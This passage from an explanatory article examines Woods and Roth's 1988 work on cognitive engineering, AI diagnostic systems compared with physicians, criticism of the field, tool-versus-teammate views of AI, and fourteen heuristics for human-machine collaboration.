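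The physicians were generalists who worked individually, whereas hospitals would usually give such hard cases to specialists or teams. References alone raised the physicians' score by 14 points, so the resources they had mattered a good deal. But Microsoft did not test physicians working with MAI-DxO, so its figures show which did better alone, but not whether a physician would improve or worsen the system's results.

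A rough calculation suggests that a physician would find it difficult to improve on the machine's diagnoses. Take 100 of the hard cases and assume, for illustration, that the physician's errors are independent of the machine's. The physician would be right in about 6 of the 17 cases that the machine missed, but wrong in about 53 of the 83 that it got right. If he always insisted on his own diagnosis, the number of correct diagnoses would fall from 83 to 36. To improve on 83, he would have to pick out most of the 6 while overruling the machine in very few of the 53. The participants in the nursing experiment were bad at this kind of sorting. In practice there may be fewer than 6 cases to find, because a case that the machine gets wrong is probably hard for the physician too.

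Woods allowed for machines that were right more often than practitioners. He called such machines "usually" correct, and still thought this was a poor standard for judging the whole system. The gap in accuracy has since grown. His advice that computers should help people reach decisions instead of recommending solutions made sense when each side had expertise the other lacked. If the machine is right more than twice as often as the practitioner, withholding its answer could lead to patients' deaths, and his advice looks too strict for this kind of diagnosis.

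The machine's answer can also correct fixation. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a patient with a blood clot in the lungs who improves and then gets worse. The medical team suspects that the medication is failing, but the AI model correctly connects the decline to a history of lupus, which can inflame the heart. The example comes from coverage of a Harvard study. Angelo's *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians* (2026) reports that the researchers compared emergency room diagnoses from physicians with those from OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from 2024.

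A person may still contribute information that the machine lacks. In a simulation, the relevant facts are available to anyone who asks, but on a ward someone has to notice that a patient looks worse than the chart suggests. Such knowledge is easily lost, and Chen and colleagues cite research showing that human groups tend to discuss shared knowledge and neglect what only one member knows. CONCERN avoids this by including nurses' worry in its score. A physician who only accepts or rejects a diagnosis has no similar way to pass on what he has seen.

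Diagnosis is also only part of the decision. Someone has to weigh the risks of a treatment and consider what the patient wants, and Microsoft's simulations did not measure treatment quality or patient outcomes. A physician who is little help in checking the diagnosis might still be valuable in deciding what to do about it.

Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients there will talk to the system while receiving their normal care, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians, who will again work without the system.

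## How has the article been used and disputed?

Later authors cite the article most visibly for its definition. Wilson and colleagues begin their review with it, and the design researcher Vivek Kant quotes the same sentence, from the article's first page, to criticize it. Sanderson instead cites the article for the cognitive systems triad.

In a chapter that Taylor & Francis republished in 2018, Kim Vicente argues for an ecological approach to human factors, which studies people together with their surroundings. He says that researchers in power plants, hospitals and air traffic control found traditional methods inadequate and independently arrived at many ecological ideas. He cites "Woods & Roth, 1988" as one example, but that could refer to either this article or the handbook chapter the pair published the same year, so the citation may not be evidence of the article's influence.

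Exaly's undated *Citation Report* lists 156 citations for the article and 126 for the handbook chapter. Exaly's *List of Publications by Year* (2024) lists 468 for Hollnagel and Woods's 1983 paper. In *Bibliometric Analysis of Human Factors (1970–2000)*, Lee, Cassano-Pinché and Vicente used the Web of Science to count citations of all 1,682 papers published in *Human Factors* in those years. By May 2001, only two had more than 100 citations, and 294 had none. The indexes and dates differ, so these figures cannot be used to rank the article, but they suggest that it is well known, though less cited than the 1983 paper, which launched cognitive systems engineering. As Lee and colleagues point out, citation counts do not measure how often a paper has guided a design decision.

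### The astronomers' timing errors

Wilson and colleagues cite the article when they refer to cognitive engineering's "pretensions" to novelty. They argue that psychologists were doing this kind of work from the beginning, and they draw their main evidence from astronomy.

In the early nineteenth century, astronomers realized that they recorded different times for the same event, such as a star crossing a marker in a telescope's eyepiece. The differences were large enough to affect navigation and mapping calculations. Astronomers called an observer's characteristic error the "personal equation" and tried to measure it. At the Greenwich observatory, George Airy had observers time an artificial star. Wilhelm Wundt, a founder of academic psychology, also worked on the problem. He published data only from participants who had practiced at least 10,000 reactions, which Wilson and colleagues take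 as an attempt to match the skill of working astronomers.

Airy's artificial star looks a lot like an early staged world, since it kept the demands of the job and let him control the event. Woods and Cook draw on the same history in *Perspectives on Human Error*, which begins with the astronomer Maskelyne firing his assistant Kinnebrook in 1796 because their observations did not match. The astronomer Bessel later studied the case and found systematic causes of the imprecision. Woods and Cook use it as an example of people blaming "human error" for a failure that had several causes.

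Wilson and colleagues credit the newer researchers with expanding the field, bringing in field methods, and insisting that designers get to know the particular work. They also agree that studying isolated mental abilities out of context can do harm. But they suspect that cognitive engineering is just a part of human factors, and they wonder how much energy its advocates waste on marketing rival brands. They warn that more esoteric terminology will make the field as hard to understand as "a post-modern novel".

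Wilson and colleagues are right that fitting machines to measured human limits is an old practice, but the questions Woods raised in 1985 about combining human and machine reasoning were much newer. The best reply to their argument is that Airy's instruments did not give advice. An observatory could measure an astronomer's delay and correct for it, but a technician using an expert system has to decide whether to trust the system's own solution to the problem. The word "nascent" in the abstract also does not imply that the field had no predecessors, and the definition of the field names cognitive psychology as one of its sources.

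### Applied science or engineering?

In *Muddling between science and engineering* (2018), Kant objects to the phrase "applied cognitive science", arguing that it makes engineering look like the mere application of scientific findings. He thinks it hides the knowledge that engineers and designers have of their own. For example, a psychologist may know how many readings an operator can keep in mind, but this does not determine how to arrange a control room that several people share and a maintenance crew has to keep running. Designers learn much of that from earlier control rooms and from trying things out. Kant acknowledges that his contrast between science and engineering is a simplification.

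The definition can be defended because Woods and Roth wrote that the field draws on the "techniques" of psychology as well as its knowledge. They wrote that these provide a foundation for design, which leaves a good deal for designers to add. Woods later described designs as hypotheses, which means researchers can also learn something about how people think from a new display. Problem-driven design starts with working out what the problem is, which Kant also wants the discipline to emphasize. His criticism therefore applies better to the definition's wording than to how Woods worked, though the wording matters because the definition is the part of the article that people quote.

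### Can the field predict anything?

In *Future Directions for Cognitive Engineering* (2018), Karen Feigh and Zarrin Chua call for more science in the field. They compare it with branches of engineering that rest on physics or chemistry, where, for example, a structural engineer can calculate whether a beam will hold before anyone makes it. They want models of perception, memory, judgment and decision making that would let designers anticipate cognitive work in a similar way, so that the field could create products instead of only informing their design.

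Such models exist for narrow problems, and Woods and Sorkin's analysis of alarms was one. Exaly lists Woods and Roth's article among the works citing a 1985 paper on the formal analysis of user complexity. Prediction becomes much harder when people adapt to a new tool, as the anesthesiologists did, or when something happens that the designer did not foresee.

Ecological interface design addresses the second of these cases. Wilson and colleagues explain that its advocates try to help operators adapt to events rather than foresee every one. A display that compares the water entering a tank with the water leaving it can reveal a leak that no designer thought of. This approach still depends on the prediction that operators will cope better with the display, but researchers can test that prediction, as Vicente did. They can't test the stronger claim, which Wilson and colleagues repeat, that such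 an interface would have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island.

The argument about prediction has since spread to human factors as a whole. De Winter and Eisma (2024), in a commentary in *Ergonomics & Human factors* subtitled "fade of a discipline", argue that the field's terms have hardly any predictive validity and that its research has almost no effect on industry. They also object to laboratory experiments in unrealistic settings, whereas Wilson and colleagues worried that the newer cognitive engineers might do too little laboratory work. Endsley and Sasangohar (2025) defend the field in *Human factors and ergonomics* as "a vital profession for today and the future".

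### What the field counts as success

The most impressive result Wilson and colleagues report is a landmine project that raised detection from 5% to 95%. They count it as a success for cognitive systems engineering, but a laboratory psychologist could also claim its method of modeling individual experts. The project improved people's skill through training, so it does not show that the field's methods produce better machines.

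In a similar project, researchers interviewed experts about the cues that signal worsening weather and built a computer-based course around those cues. Pilots who took the course became better at detecting bad weather in simulated flights. Both projects had a measurable outcome, the number of correct detections.

Most workplaces have no such measure, and Wilson and colleagues report that advocates often struggle to quantify their gains. Advocates also point to failures where designers did not use cognitive systems engineering. The FBI abandoned a $170 million computer system that lacked many of the functions its agents needed, reportedly because the agency had left it to software developers to define how its work was done. The failure shows the harm of not understanding the work, but careful developers from another tradition might also have avoided it.

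McCarthy (2024), in *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities*, reports that measured gains from combining people with AI have also been scarce. He gives one example from chemistry, where people and machines tried to identify compounds with certain properties. Chemists alone were right about 66% of the time and the machine alone about 72%. When the chemists' intuition guided the machine's data gathering, accuracy rose to about 76%. These chemists helped decide what the machine would learn from. That may be easier to do well than spotting errors in a machine's finished answers, which the nurses in Woods's experiment had to do.

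### Tool, teammate or joint activity?

McCarthy's review compares three ways of thinking about AI at work. It cites Woods's 1985 article but not this one, so it belongs to the wider tradition but is not evidence of this article's influence.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman is the best-known advocate of treating AI as a tool, or "supertool". He proposes that users preview what the system will do, choose and start an action, and then manage it as it runs. He wants to combine high automation with high human control, as in a digital camera that sets focus and exposure automatically while the photographer decides what to shoot. His main concern is that calling AI a "teammate" can obscure a person's responsibility for the result. Another advocate, Sarkar, points out that nobody describes a carpenter as collaborating with a hammer.

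"Tool" has a narrower meaning here than in the title of Woods and Roth's article. Their subject includes machines that reason about the problem, which a hammer cannot do. McCarthy reports a related criticism that cameras and navigation devices are too simple to represent the complex work for which people propose AI teammates. He also thinks Shneiderman's side confuses being a teammate with being like a human.

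Supporters of the teammate view draw on research about human teams. Researchers disagree about what a machine must do to qualify as a teammate. In 2007 Groom and Nass argued that teammates must share mental models and a common goal, trust each other, and be willing to put the group's needs first, and they concluded that machines could not be teammates. Other researchers require only that a machine make decisions in its domain, respond to new problems and coordinate with others. Some prefer to compare AI with working animals. A bomb-detection dog, for example, is useful to its handler because it can smell things the handler can't, and it does not need to resemble the handler.

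The joint-activity view, which restates Woods's 1985 position in newer language, sets both labels aside and focuses on measuring the whole team's performance. It provides a way to compare the other two proposals, though it doesn't specify what an AI system should be like. Designers could build one version of a system that waits for commands and another that offers suggestions, then see which gets better results with the same users on the same cases.

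McCarthy accepts the joint-activity approach to measurement and, within it, finds the idea of machines as teammates compelling. He argues that people have long experience of teamwork and will treat intelligent machines as teammates whether or not designers intend it. He cites evidence that people are polite even to very basic computers. But people who readily attribute minds to machines also tend to trust them more, which is dangerous when the machine is wrong. McCarthy asks whether designers could prevent unpleasant surprises by making a system seem less like a person.

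*Applying HCAI in Developing Effective Human-AI Teaming* (Xu and Gao, 2024) tries to combine the idea of AI as a teammate with human control. It builds on Hollnagel and Woods's concept of joint cognitive systems but, like McCarthy, does not cite the 1988 article. In Xu and Gao's framework, the person and the AI are both cognitive agents that perceive a situation, understand it and predict what will happen next. The two share goals, trust and decisions, but the person has ultimate authority.

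Xu and Gao's main example is driving. The standard levels of automated driving classify cars by what they can do, and the driver's role is often to supervise. They consider that role unsustainable and want driver and car to share the driving, with responsibilities that shift as conditions change. In an emergency, the human would still have the final say, by remote control if necessary.

That last condition is hard to reconcile with the rest, because a driver who has handed over most of the work may have only seconds to understand the situation before using this authority. This is a version of Woods's double bind. Xu and Gao present a conceptual framework without testing it, and say that it needs validation. In *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, Xu (2025) again insists on human leadership and acknowledges the concern that the language of teaming could lead to a loss of control.

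### Fourteen rules for designers

Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) give more practical advice in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*. They present fourteen heuristics, or rules of thumb, for designing or inspecting a system. Usability experts have long used such rules to check whether software is easy to operate, and these extend the approach to checking whether a machine works well with people. The paper cites several works by Woods, some written with Roth, but not the 1988 article.

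One rule is to use the least assertive technology that will do the job. Jalaeian and colleagues rank the ways a machine can intervene, here illustrated with invented examples of a physician ordering a drug:

| Intervention, from least to most assertive | Example |
|---|---|
| Displaying | Show kidney test results beside the order |
| Highlighting | Mark an abnormal result |
| Recommending | Suggest a lower dose |
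| Interrupting | Show a warning that the physician must acknowledge |
| Hard stop | Block the order until the physician enters a reason |
| Takeover | Change the dose |

The reason for restraint is that a wrong intervention does more damage when it is forceful. The nursing experiment, which Morey and Rayo helped run, fits this rule. But accurate predictions also helped more than annotations did, so restraint gives up some benefit when the predictions are right.

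Another rule is to put data in context. A marathon runner's resting heart rate may be low enough to keep setting off a hospital alarm. If the display shows the patient's normal rate next to the current one, a nurse can see that the alarm threshold is wrong for this patient.

Two of the rules are that designers should let people override automation and should leave them enough time to take part in what it does. For the first, Jalaeian and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 Max, whose automation kept pushing the nose down while the pilots fought to regain control, in two crashes that killed 346 people. The second rule matters because an override button is of little use to someone too busy with other tasks to notice that the machine needs correcting.

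The last rule may be the hardest to follow. It calls for revealing when the machine's interpretation of the world is wrong, even if the machine cannot detect the error. Suppose mud on a sensor makes a self-driving car register obstacles on a clear road. The car may assign high confidence to those obstacles, so a confidence score won't help. Displaying the camera image beside the car's interpretation would at least give a person the chance to notice the mismatch.

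Jalaeian and colleagues also recommend explaining how a system works in general and why it reached a particular result. They expect such explanations to reduce overconfidence, but the research that Chen and colleagues reviewed is less encouraging.

Jalaeian and colleagues developed the fourteen rules from a review of 120 articles and two rounds of feedback. In the first round, eight practitioners applied a preliminary set to five designs. After revisions, thirteen others each used the rules to evaluate two technologies. They scored every rule from 1 (clearly violated) to 5 (clearly applied), explained their scores and commented on the wording. The researchers then revised the rules again.

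This process could show whether designers understood the rules and found them usable, but it did not compare products designed with and without the rules. The paper also does not report how closely the thirteen evaluators agreed. Jalaeian and colleagues themselves call for testing in practice.
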